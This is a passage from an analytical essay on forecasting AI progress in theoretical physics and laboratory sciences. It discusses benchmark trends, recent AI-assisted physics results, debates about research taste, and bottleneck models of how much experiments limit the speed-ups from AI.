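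The trend line was more accurate than the crowd, but it is uncertain because each score comes from only 48 problems. If GPT-5 Pro had solved two more and GPT-5.4 Pro two fewer, the same calculation would give 76%. Still, a probability of 4% was far too low for an outcome that a simple calculation put in the middle of the plausible range. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey made a similar mistake on Cybench by arguing that the tasks were hard instead of extrapolating from the existing scores.

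Judgement helps when it supplies facts that the scores don't contain. Steinhardt's list of coming improvements was useful because he knew what researchers were likely to try. Judgement helps less when it is just a feeling that a test is too hard for AI to pass soon. Even good forecasters make this mistake. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, predicted in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought her prediction had probably failed, although the evidence was more ambiguous than she had first assumed (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

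### What correction to apply

When a benchmark has several scores between about 10% and 90%, the forecast should start from a trend line that includes past jumps, such as the arrival of reasoning models. The apparent difficulty of the remaining questions is not a reason to lower the forecast. For forecasts based on judgement instead, multiplying the odds by about 1.7 would have corrected the typical error in this record.

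The range around the forecast needs a bigger change than the central estimate. Suppose a panel of experts predicts a score of 50% (odds of 1) on a physics test next year. The correction raises the central estimate to 63%. If the panel's error could be as large as the worst ones in the table, the score could be anywhere from 27% (odds 2.7 times lower than the panel's) to 96% (23 times higher). This range is very wide, but a narrower one would have missed the error in either Metaculus' forecast for FrontierMath or Manifold's for Tier 4.

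When an achievement has no partial scores leading up to it, forecasters have no trend line to correct. Forecasts of such achievements have been wrong by years, and since 2021 the large errors have all been in the same direction. Nobody knew enough to justify probabilities of 2% or 4% over several years, and about 10% to 30% would have been more defensible for Olympiad gold. Raising every such probability to 90% would be just as bad, since 68 of djbinder's 100 problems are still open. Forecasting how many problems on a list will be solved is usually better than forecasting whether a particular one will be. In the recent six-month period, 32 of the 100 were solved. If the same share of the remaining problems were solved in the next six months, that would be another 22. The number could be lower because the remaining problems are probably harder, or higher because of better models.

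## From solving physics problems to doing physics research

The mathematics forecasts concerned problems that had already been stated. Theoretical physicists do much of their work before they have such a problem, so a trend in solved problems may cover only part of their job. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all 50 problems from Chandra and colleagues, who point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in a project. Physicists must first choose a question, decide which features of the real world to ignore, and turn the rest into a calculation. Afterwards, they must check the result against nature.

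The 1957 theory of superconductivity went through all of these stages. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer asked why some metals lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero. They ignored nearly everything about a real metal except a weak attraction between electrons, and then looked for the lowest-energy state of electrons that pair up. They calculated that the energy needed to break a pair, divided by the temperature at which superconductivity sets in (in matching units), should be 3.53. Experiments give about 3.5 for tin and 4.3 for lead, so the idealisation suits tin better. A typical benchmark question would supply the idealisation and ask for the predicted ratio.

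### Calculating

In August 2026, Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to work on scattering amplitudes, set AI companies a challenge in a post on his blog 4gravitons, *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026). Physicists use scattering amplitudes to calculate how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. They build up the answer from successive corrections called loops, and the work typically grows exponentially or faster with the number of loops. Von Hippel asked for the six-particle amplitude to nine loops in N=4 super Yang–Mills theory, an idealised relative of the theories behind the nuclear forces. Lance Dixon of Stanford and colleagues had calculated it to three loops in 2011 and eight in 2023, as 张 reported in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (2026).

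Anthropic announced on September 25 that Claude had reached nine loops. Two of the company's physicists gave Fable 5.1, a publicly available model, one prompt describing the problem, then asked only for progress reports every few hours. Claude used the "bootstrap", a method that Dixon and others had developed. It starts from a general expression with unknown coefficients and uses physical requirements to determine them. As a toy example, suppose the answer has the form $ax + by$, stays the same when $x$ and $y$ swap places, and equals 1 when both are one half. The swap requires $a = b$, and the known value then makes both 1. The nine-loop answer has more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients. Claude calculated them by two independent routes that agreed on every one, and Dixon verified the result. Each route cost about $1,000 to $2,000, and one used 96 processors for about a week, according to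 第一财经's *从物理难题到哥德巴赫猜想，头部AI公司加速挺进科学研究前沿* (2026).

Von Hippel had wanted a problem that was hard because of the computing power it needed. As he explains in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it, whereas computation seemed a more solid test. He expected that an AI would need a new technique to get by on an academic's budget. It didn't, because the known method turned out to be affordable. In a follow-up post, *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026), he describes the problem as having "a clear recipe" and reports that another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. The calculation is therefore strong evidence that an agent can carry out a long, delicate method almost unsupervised, and weak evidence about inventing one. Dixon, too, said that Claude had mainly used tools that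 physicists had built, and that new physical principles would be the real breakthrough. (Anthropic paid von Hippel for his guest post and he hasn't seen the model's logs, but anyone can check the published files.)

返朴's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) describes two results on black holes that followed in November. In 1983 Stephen Hawking and Don Page found that in a certain theoretical universe, hot gas suddenly gives way to a black hole at a critical temperature. Physicists can study the same change in a quantum theory without gravity, defined on the boundary of that universe. Whether the change is sudden there depends on a calculation that physicists had set out in 2003 but nobody had finished. Several copies of Claude shared the work, recalculated each step independently, and found that the change is sudden.

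In the other result, Claude found the exact upper limit that consistency places on the mass of the lightest black hole in a simplified universe with two dimensions of space. It used a method from the problem of packing spheres in many dimensions. Thomas Hartman and colleagues had already published a link between sphere packing and quantum gravity in 2019, so borrowing the method may be less creative than it sounds. Anthropic acknowledges that neither result directly describes our universe.

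Experts also use these models in their own research. Kagan-Kans reports that Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers, and that Juan Maldacena uses OpenAI's models to search the literature and do calculations that "in the past were maybe too long". The physicist Emre Onur Kahya had Claude Opus 5.5 recreate the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours. The original had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. Chandra and colleagues cite several papers as examples of experts working with agents. One proves that the Veneziano amplitude, the 1968 formula from which string theory grew, has a property called positivity, which a theory needs to avoid negative probabilities.

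### Turning a question into a calculation

OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory is the clearest case of a problem that was hard even to formulate. In 1954 Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that now describes every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists use it through thoroughly tested approximations and simulations, but as 4gravitons explains in *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), nobody had shown that the exact quantum theory follows from sensible axioms.

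In late October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had done this for the pure theory, which has force carriers but no matter particles. The written proof is 1,147 pages long. OpenAI took it to David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory, and Gross formed a committee with four other experts.

A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to decide whether its definitions describe the right theory. The committee concentrated on that decision, and said in its November 25 statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. So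 the model could supply an enormous proof, but experts still had to work out what it needed to prove. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

According to 返朴, some critics say that the official description of the Millennium Prize problem rules out this weak kind of existence proof, and that OpenAI therefore exaggerated in calling the result half a solution. The other half, showing that the theory's lightest particles have mass, remains open. 字母榜's *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that OpenAI also announced constructions of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and the strong force, and of a unified theory that would extend the Standard Model of particle physics to very small scales. The committee has released the remaining material without assessing it. Even a correct construction of a unified theory would show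 only that the theory is consistent. Other unified theories may also be consistent, and physicists would need experiments to choose between them.

Physicists mostly reacted calmly because accelerator experiments had shown decades earlier that Yang–Mills theory works. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin dismissed the proof as tidying up for people who are fussy about mathematics, according to 果壳's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), which retells many of Kagan-Kans's interviews.

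Matthew Schwartz, a particle theorist at Harvard, has delegated the middle of a project to AI more fully than most. He guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation using only text prompts and never edited the files himself. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic Demonstrates AI’s Capacity for Frontier Theoretical Physics* reports that this took two weeks instead of the usual year. The work went through more than 110 drafts, about eight a day, so Schwartz was supervising closely. By October he had 20 sessions open at once, each on a different problem and with 10 to 20 agents, for a total of 200 to 400. He can't have supervised many of those agents as closely as he did the work on the first paper.

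### How far physics trails mathematics

Aaronson said that some physicists he knows put AI progress in physics 6 to 12 months behind AI progress in mathematics. Whether that is right depends on which achievements one compares.

| Achievement | Mathematics | Physics | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% on hard problems with checkable answers | September 2026 | October 2026 | 1 month |
| First major AI-led breakthrough | May 2026 | None by early December | More than 6 months |

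GPT-6 Astra earned the 98% scores on both FrontierMath Tier 4 and TheoPhysEval, so the month between them reflects only when people ran and published the tests. AI progress in physics calculation therefore hardly lags progress in math.

For breakthroughs, the lag starts from the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In his 2026 public lecture at Perimeter, summarised in 机器之心's *Hinton盛赞，Gemini核心贡献者演讲* (2026), Brown called it the first major mathematical breakthrough by an LLM. If physics trails by 6 to 12 months, the first comparable result in physics should come between November 2026 and May 2027. The early end of that range has passed. The Yang–Mills proof would meet the deadline if it counted as physics, but it is a mathematical result about a theory that physicists already trusted. So far, the record gives only a minimum lag for breakthroughs, and the actual lag could still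 be two years or ten.

Aaronson explains the lag by noting that AI training depends on checking answers, and that mathematics and programming have their own ways of doing so. This also casts doubt on the idea that physics will follow mathematics by a fixed number of months. That would make sense if physics needed the same abilities at a slightly higher level. But if physics also needs a kind of feedback that mathematics doesn't, we can't use progress in mathematics to predict how much longer physics will take.

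### The argument about taste

Chandra and colleagues ask why agents that calculate so well have led no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Part of their answer is that when a problem proves too hard, a good researcher looks for a simpler one that is just as interesting, and in their experience agents don't do this well. Agents also seem to lack "taste". When asked to propose new problems, they concentrate on details that a physicist might find dull. The group can't quantify these impressions and accepts that other researchers may have had different experiences.

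How much this matters depends on the kind of physics. Daniel Harlow, who studies black holes and quantum gravity at MIT, says that most of his work goes into deciding what to do, and that by the time he can calculate he may have finished 95% of it. If calculation takes the other 5%, an agent that did it instantly would make a project only

$$\frac{1}{0.95} \approx 1.05$$

times as fast. Schwartz's calculation went about 26 times as fast, two weeks instead of a year. Both men are theoretical physicists, and a single forecast for "theoretical physics" would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

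Some measurements support the argument about taste. *FrontierPhysics* found lapses of physical intuition, and *IdeaTaste* found that AI-written research proposals only loosely matched later papers. But the first tests judgement within a project, and the second tests resemblance to what people went on to publish. Neither shows whether an agent can recognise a question worth several years of work.

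The best reason for caution about the argument is that impressions of these models go out of date quickly. Around May, a frontier model failed the unpublished problem that led Suvrat Raju, one of the coordinators of *TheoPhysEval*, to build the collection. In September the leading models solved about 60% of the problems, and in October Astra solved 98%. That improvement was in calculation, though, on problems with right answers, and there is no right answer to which question a physicist should choose. Chandra and colleagues concede that physicists are "far from a consensus" about what is interesting, so some of the models' apparent lack of taste could just be taste that differs from the assessor's.

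An AI agent's ability to change direction should be measurable. Many published papers began as attempts at a different problem that proved too hard. Physicists could give agents the original problem without mentioning the eventual paper, and record how often they switch to another problem that specialists consider worth solving. The evidence is now only anecdotal, but repeating this test with each new generation of models would produce a trend line.

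### Brown's comparison with chess

Brown expects judgement to improve along with everything else, and his main evidence is computer chess. In the Perimeter lecture, he divided its history into four eras. Chess programs began as toys, when a reasonable move was impressive. They then became tools, useful for endgames or memorising openings. In the third era, the strongest player was a partnership between a grandmaster and a computer, which Brown calls a centaur. Now programs are superhuman, and the best a grandmaster can do in such a partnership is let the computer play.

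Brown thinks science will go through almost the same stages. For a long time, chess programs were better at tactics and worse at strategy than humans of the same overall strength, and he sees that pattern in today's LLMs. They are good at applying known techniques and worse at judging where a project should go, but he says this gap is closing quickly. He also points out that chess programs kept improving after they reached human level. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Physics Professors Are Using AI Models as Physics Tutors* also reports his observation that grandmasters have learned things from computers that no human knew before.

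It helps to look at how strategy improved in chess. A plan that pays off after 15 moves takes judgement from a player who can see only five moves ahead, but a program that looks 20 moves ahead can find it by search. Later programs also learned by playing against themselves, and training strengthened whatever led to wins, strategic or tactical. Both methods depend on a fixed rule for who has won. So does the steadily rising line in Brown's graph, which uses Elo ratings. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score is

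$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Under the Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points in their games, so the ratings can be checked against game results. Physicists have no similar rating for research, because there is no equivalent of a game result for comparing two research directions.

Agents could still make up for weak taste by trying many questions, just as chess programs made up for weak strategy by searching many moves. At Astra's average cost of $2.33 for a day-long problem, $10,000 would pay for about 4,300 calculations. If only one question in 100 were worth asking, that would still produce 43 worthwhile results at about $233 each. A chess program can determine who won from the rules of the game, but someone would have to review the 4,300 calculations to find the worthwhile ones, which would take a physicist more than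 two years at an hour each.

Physicists already have more papers than they can read. In the first ten months of 2026, researchers posted about 30% more papers on high-energy theory to the main preprint server than a year earlier. The increase had not exceeded 8% in any of the previous 20 years. Schwartz thinks many of the new papers are badly written but probably sound.

A model might also learn to do the sorting, by training on experts' ratings or on which past papers turned out to matter. Nothing rules this out, and it would be the closest thing to learning from wins. But the feedback would come slowly, because physicists can take decades to recognise an important idea, and the model would learn their fashions along with their judgement.

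### Quantum gravity

The comparison with chess is weakest in quantum gravity, where physicists want a theory that combines general relativity with quantum mechanics. Particle collisions would show strong quantum effects of gravity at an energy of about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ GeV, and the Large Hadron Collider reaches $1.36 \times 10^{4}$ GeV. With magnets of the same strength, the radius of a ring has to grow in proportion to the energy, so the collider's 4.3 kilometres would become

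$$4.3 \text{ km} \times \frac{1.2 \times 10^{19}}{1.36 \times 10^{4}} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{15} \text{ km}$$

or about 400 light years. Physicists have proposed several indirect tests, but none has yet produced much.

Better reasoning can't fully replace the missing data. Suppose two theories, $T_1$ and $T_2$, are both consistent and fit everything measured so far, which we can call $E$. Bayes' rule gives their relative odds as

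$$\frac{P(T_1 \mid E)}{P(T_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid T_1)}{P(E \mid T_2)} \times \frac{P(T_1)}{P(T_2)}$$

If both theories predict the existing measurements equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the measurements don't help us choose between them. An AI could help by proving that one of the theories is inconsistent after all, or by finding a feasible experiment on which they disagree. Producing a third theory of the same kind would only make the choice harder, and Karch says that the field already has enough ideas but too few experiments.

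A recent paper shows how hard it is to judge such work. On November 25, 2026, Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works at OpenAI, posted a proposed quantum theory of gravity. He had developed some of its calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra, over months of exchanges that used about 400 million tokens. The next day, Oppenheim replied in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) that Chandrasekaran's paper "doesn't even come close" to establishing such a theory. He had asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this approach and check the paper against each one. They listed 21 and concluded that the paper solved one minor obstacle, sidestepped seven, dealt with six only by assumption and did not mention the other seven.

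Oppenheim is not neutral, having worked on a competing theory, and did not check every detail of the agents' work. But the main objections don't depend on the tally. Oppenheim proposes three quick checks for any candidate theory: it should give the right entropy for a black hole by counting its microscopic states, have the symmetry of general relativity, and reduce to general relativity when quantum effects are negligible. In Oppenheim's view, Chandrasekaran's paper establishes none of these.

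So quantum gravity does have tests, although they can only reject a theory. They would be much more powerful if, as string theorists hope, very few consistent theories exist. Lean (the proof checker used for the Riemann hypothesis) can't apply these tests until physicists agree on a formal statement of what a quantum theory of gravity is. The Yang–Mills committee had trouble with that step even for a theory that physicists have used for 70 years.

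### What a scaling forecast covers

*Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) argues that physics varies so much in its scale, infrastructure and standards of evidence that machine learning spreads through it unevenly. Forecasters can allow for this by treating each stage of the work separately and deciding in advance what would count as progress.

| Stage | How well a scaling forecast covers it | What would show that the gap is closing |
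|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Poorly, since nobody has a score to extend | Specialists take up questions that agents proposed |
| Finding the idealisation | Poorly | Agents choose what to ignore, and experiments bear them out |
| Turning it into a calculation | Partly, through tests on whole projects | Experts accept an agent's formulation without strengthening it |
| Calculating | Well, until the tests saturate | Agents do calculations that known methods make unaffordable |
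| Checking against nature | Hardly at all | An agent's prediction comes before the measurement that confirms it |

Extrapolation is therefore most useful for perturbative calculations, numerical work and mathematical physics, and least useful for quantum gravity and attempts to replace an accepted theory. Much of everyday research lies in between, and the best measure to track there is the pass rate on whole projects, despite its short history.

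Von Hippel's August post contains another target for calculation, which is whether N=8 supergravity, a simplified theory that includes gravity, gives infinite answers at seven loops. Someone should first estimate how much computing power the known method would need. Otherwise, as in the nine-loop case, a success might show only that people had overestimated the difficulty. If an agent settled the question with a small fraction of that computing power, it would probably have found a better method, which the nine-loop calculation didn't require.

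At a conference in March 2026, Schwartz showed a slide that read "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not", as Chua reports in *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* (2026). In the autumn he predicted that by the summer of 2027 AI would do most of the creative steps of research itself and write papers from start to finish, and that a year later people would no longer understand what it was doing. To test the 2027 prediction fairly, researchers could give agents only a broad subject, such as black holes, and let them choose the question. Referees would then judge the agents' papers alongside physicists' papers without knowing which were which.

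## Extending the forecast to laboratory sciences

A theorist with a good AI agent can finish a day's calculation in about an hour, but a biologist with the same agent still has to wait for cells to grow. A forecast for a laboratory science therefore has to estimate both how good AI will become at the work around the experiments and how much of a project that work takes up.

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI used the same kind of S-shaped curve as for FrontierMath to forecast progress on work that supports experiments. It expected AI to solve the existing tests on laboratory protocols by 2030. Public tests of docking, which means predicting how a small molecule such as a drug sits in a protein, were on track to be solved within "the next few years". Predicting interactions between arbitrary pairs of proteins would take longer. AI already beat conventional weather forecasts by 10% to 30% on variables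 such as temperature and wind, and Epoch expected further gains, especially for rare events such as hurricanes.

### Protocol questions

To write a protocol question, an expert introduces an error into a written procedure, such as a wrong incubation temperature, and describes the failed result. The model has to work out what went wrong. The best-known set, ProtocolQA, was originally multiple choice, but Epoch's forecast was for the harder version without answer options.

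OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra 41.4% on 108 such questions. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience took the same test, and their 80th-percentile score was 54%. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports 87.0% on an open-ended ProtocolQA. Grok 4.5 is probably not twice as good as Astra at this, since OpenAI asks how to fix the procedure while xAI asks for the single most important mistake, and the two companies may also mark answers differently. Epoch's forecast has nearly come true on xAI's version, but on OpenAI's version Astra still scores below the 80th-percentile scientist.

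Results differ again on other versions of the test. OpenAI had scientists write up 52 unpublished procedures they had used themselves, with three questions on each. Astra scored 48.4%, and the 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of 125 questions on longer protocols, some of which the model has to read from a PDF. ProtoPilot, a system described in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026), has the highest score on that set at 63.2%, but Gemini 3 Pro with tools is about one point behind, well within the margin of error.

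| Test | System | Score | 80th-percentile expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, OpenAI's version | GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 54% |
| ProtocolQA, xAI's version | Grok 4.5 | 87.0% | not given |
| Unpublished protocols | GPT-6 Astra | 48.4% | 36.4% |
| LABBench2 protocols | ProtoPilot | 63.2% | not given |

Astra's scores are probably a little too low because it refuses some biology questions for safety reasons. Counting every refusal as a success would raise them to 45.4% and 63.5%, which wouldn't change how Astra ranks against the experts. The low human scores are more worrying because they may mean that some questions have several defensible answers. That would limit the highest achievable score, much as faulty answer keys did in physics. A forecast that AI will "solve" such a test should specify the version and the score.

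### Docking and weather

Docking has a clearer definition of success. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), a prediction usually counts as successful if the molecule's atoms are typically within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their measured positions. It is hard to tell whether a program has learned how molecules bind or has memorised similar cases.

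*MIRAGE* (2026) compared 50 proteins from familiar families with 50 from new ones. Boltz-2, an open program similar to AlphaFold, succeeded on 66% of the familiar proteins and 46% of the new ones. A classical docking program also dropped, from 86% to 62%. It scored higher than Boltz-2 partly because it was given each protein's measured shape, which Boltz-2 had to predict. Because both programs did worse on the new families, Boltz-2's drop, which looks like memorisation, may simply mean that those families were harder.

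The evidence for memorisation is stronger when Boltz-2 runs without related proteins from other organisms, which it normally uses as a guide to structure. Its score on familiar families stayed at 66%, but it got one of 50 right on new families. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) cites another test, Runs N' Poses, which used 2,600 complexes measured after the models' training cutoff and found that the models largely memorise how molecules sit in proteins.

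Even so, accuracy on the hardest cases is improving. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-design company owned by Alphabet, announced in February that its new system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult generalisation test. Dubach gives the scores as 50% for the new system and about 23% for AlphaFold 3. Epoch's forecast for the public benchmarks therefore looks reasonable, but a drug company usually cares most about unfamiliar proteins, and even the best system fails on those half the time.

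Weather prediction has moved faster. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Aardvark Weather replaced the whole conventional forecasting pipeline with a single AI system in 2025, and several AI models have gone into operational use. Another, FourCastNet 3, produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes. Meteorologists have traditionally thought that forecasts for a particular day stop being useful after about two weeks, and producing them faster doesn't extend that limit.

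Weather is an unusually favourable case because every forecast can be checked against the weather that follows. Checking a ten-day forecast takes ten days and adds no cost, and there are decades of records to train on. Hurricanes are harder to forecast, partly because there are so few of them. Biologists often have to pay for each additional data point.

### Epoch's four obstacles

Better scores don't automatically change how scientists work. Epoch AI names four things that can get in the way: unreliable answers, the trouble of fitting AI into existing work, cost, and a lack of specialist data. It rated each one by field:

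| Field | Reliability | Fit with existing work | Cost | Specialist data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting molecules | Serious obstacle | Little obstacle | Little obstacle | Serious obstacle |
| Desk research in biology | Some obstacle | Probably manageable | Little obstacle | Probably manageable |
| Weather | Unclear | Little obstacle | Probably manageable | Probably manageable |
| Mathematics | Probably manageable | Unclear | Little obstacle | Probably manageable |

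The mathematics row is a useful check on the others. Epoch was unsure about the fit because mathematicians might have to start writing formal proofs, with "little real-world success so far". A year later AI systems were writing the formal proofs themselves, which mostly removed the obstacle. This could happen so quickly because nobody had to build or measure anything. The two serious obstacles in molecular biology are different because checking a prediction about a new molecule, or getting more data like it, usually requires an experiment.

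Reliability matters more in laboratory work than in chat. Mistakes compound over the steps of an experiment, as they do in a long calculation, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card notes that one weak step can limit the success of a whole biology project. Each failure in a wet laboratory (one that handles chemicals and living material) may delay the work by a week, whereas an agent working on software could run the tests and try again within minutes.

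For running the models, cost seems the least serious of the four obstacles. Epoch notes that the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling at least tenfold a year. That figure doesn't include reagents, instruments or technicians' wages, which AI hasn't made cheaper yet.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose that AI can speed up a share $p$ of a project's time, and that it makes that share $s$ times as fast. The rest takes as long as before, so

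$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI speeds up desk work but not experiments, the time spent on experiments limits how much faster a project can go. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and the same limit applied to Harlow's hypothetical project in quantum gravity. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 days of desk work and 40 of experiments. If AI makes the desk work ten times as fast, those 60 days become 6 and the project takes 46 days, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the desk work took no time at all, the project would still need 40 days, so the speed-up can never exceed 2.5 times.

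Increasing $s$ therefore soon makes little difference. Schwartz's calculation with Claude went about 26 times as fast as usual, but at $s = 26$ this project would be only 2.4 times as fast, barely better than at $s = 10$. Epoch AI predicted in 2025, based on software engineering at the time, that AI assistants would eventually raise productivity within scientific tasks by 10% to 20%. At the top of that range, $s = 1.2$, the project would take 90 days instead of 100. A forecaster who expects AI to transform desk work and one who expects it to help a little would choose very different values of $s$, but their estimates for this project would all fall between 40 and 90 days.

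The share $p$ has to be a share of elapsed time, which is hard to determine. The physicists behind *FrontierPhysics* reported that their original projects took about 270 days on average, but You and colleagues put the total at just over 8,000 hours for 56 tasks. That would be about 143 hours per project, or 18 full working days. Perhaps some contributors didn't report their hours. But if the figures are roughly right, most of those 270 days went on waiting, teaching or other projects, and an agent that saved every working hour might not produce the result much sooner.

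### Physics, materials and drugs

Time shares for experimental physics and chemistry vary so much between projects that a single figure would mean little. The first four rows below therefore use assumed shares, and the fifth comes from published drug-development times:

| Kind of project | Share AI can speed up | Speed-up at $s = 10$ | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching existing telescope data | 80% (assumed) | 3.6× | 5× |
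| Making and testing a new material | 50% (assumed) | 1.8× | 2× |
| A tabletop physics experiment | 40% (assumed) | 1.6× | 1.7× |
| Building and running a new collider | 20% (assumed) | 1.2× | 1.25× |
| A drug for a new target, from first research to approval | 78% at most | 3.3× | 4.5× |

"Experimental physics" covers three of these rows. Searching an archive of telescope images is more like software engineering than like building accelerators. *FrontierPhysics* includes experimental topics, but its agents work on a computer and are given any data they need, so a rising score would mainly support a forecast for the desk-based part of experimental physics.

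For the drug row, Epoch AI cites a median of 28 years from the start of research on a new biological target to the first clinical trials, and typically another eight years for trials and approval. The early research is therefore 78% of the 36-year total. If AI made all of that research ten times as fast, it would take 2.8 years, and the whole process would take 10.8. But much of the early research is laboratory work. If AI could speed up only half of the early research, the whole process would take $14 + 1.4 + 8 = 23.4$ years, a speed-up of only about 1.5 times.

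AI could therefore save the most time in early research, but patients wouldn't notice for years. A drug that enters its first trial in January 2027 would typically reach the market around 2035, whatever AI can do by then. Epoch concluded that few if any of the drugs approved by 2030 would have benefited even from the AI tools of 2025. Dubach wrote in 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration had never approved an AI-discovered drug.

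The formula also doesn't account for drug candidates that fail. About half of the candidates that enter each of the three trial phases fail, so about $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ pass all three. If AI found better candidates and 70% passed each phase, 34% would pass all three. The same number of candidates would then yield 2.7 times as many drugs, although no drug would arrive sooner. Speed and yield therefore need separate forecasts, and trials limit speed far more than they limit yield.

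One early case shows that AI can speed up drug discovery, but that testing the drug in patients still takes time. Insilico Medicine, a drug company, used AI to pick a target for a fatal lung-scarring disease and to design a drug for it. The company says it took under 30 months to get from choosing the target to the first human trial. In 2025 it published a trial with 71 patients. Over 12 weeks, average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. This is encouraging, but the groups were very small, the trial mainly tested safety, and longer trials were still needed.

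### What happened in real laboratories

Automated laboratories have done best where an experiment is small, cheap and easy to repeat. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 that they had connected GPT-5 to a laboratory where robots did most of the handling. They wanted to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells by changing the mixture of ingredients. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, the robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, production cost 40% less than with the previous best method. People still prepared reagents, and the result covers a single protein.

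This problem is close to ideal for an AI agent because every mixture gives a numerical result within hours, and thousands fit on small plastic plates. By contrast, an agent improving a battery would have to charge and discharge each version for months to find out how long it lasts.

Automation can also produce wrong results faster. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalyzed the X-ray data and concluded that none of them was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than in the predicted materials. The robots could mix and heat powders well enough, but the software that interpreted the X-ray data accepted identifications on too little evidence.

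LLMs seem to help people do experiments by hand less than the models' exam scores would lead us to expect. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks over several weeks, 77 with LLMs and the internet and 76 with the internet alone. Four of the people with LLMs completed the core series, as did five of those without. People with LLMs did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and the models are now well over a year old. But the same models were already doing very well on biology tests, and access to them didn't make beginners competent technicians.

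General-purpose robots are at an earlier stage than the models. *BioProVLA-Agent* (May 2026), a low-cost robot system, uses an LLM to turn a written procedure into a list of actions. In a comparison of five models on that step, the best, Qwen3.6-Plus, missed about a quarter of the actions that human annotators had listed, and about a third of the actions it did list were wrong. The comparison left out the leading closed models, which might do much better. The five tested models did even worse at stating what must be true before and after each action, such as whether a tube is already open, which a robot must know to work unsupervised.

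### Whether the limit will loosen

Sceptics about fast progress in these fields treat the experimental share as fixed. Cells divide at their own rate, trial results have to wait until patients have gone through the trial, and ethics committees and regulators meet on their own schedules. On this view, AI will bring laboratory sciences close to the limits in the table and then stop helping. Epoch holds a mild version of this view, expecting the physical parts of research to have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030.

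Optimists reply that AI can reduce the experimental share too. If better choices, simulation or robots make the experiments take $r$ times less time, the formula becomes

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p)/r + p/s}$$

In the 100-day project, halving the 40 days of experiments brings the total down to 26 days. This speed-up of 3.8 is larger than the one from making the desk work instantaneous. So the disagreement is mostly about $r$, which the usual benchmarks don't measure.

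In some real cases, $r$ was well above 1. Matthew Higgins, a malaria researcher whom Epoch AI quotes, had struggled for years to work out the details of a structure, and succeeded by combining his group's own model with AlphaFold's prediction. Simulation is also getting much faster. According to *El Agente Fármaco* (2026), Boltz-2 predicts how strongly a drug binds almost as accurately as detailed physical simulations do, and runs over 1,000 times faster. But Boltz-2 replaces another computer program, so it saves laboratory time only if chemists trust it enough to leave some molecules untested.

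How far laboratory scientists should trust a general-purpose model is an open question, and OpenAI has some of the best evidence on it. A biotechnology company supplied unpublished measurements of how 411 single changes to the human protein SHP2 affect its activity. Models received about half of the results and predicted the rest. Astra explained about 40% of the variation, up from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol but short of the 60% mark OpenAI had set after consulting outside experts. On a second task, predicting how well altered virus shells of a kind used in gene therapy would assemble, both models had a rank correlation of 0.53, below the mark of 0.60. A laboratory could use such predictions to decide what to test first, but it would still need to run the tests.

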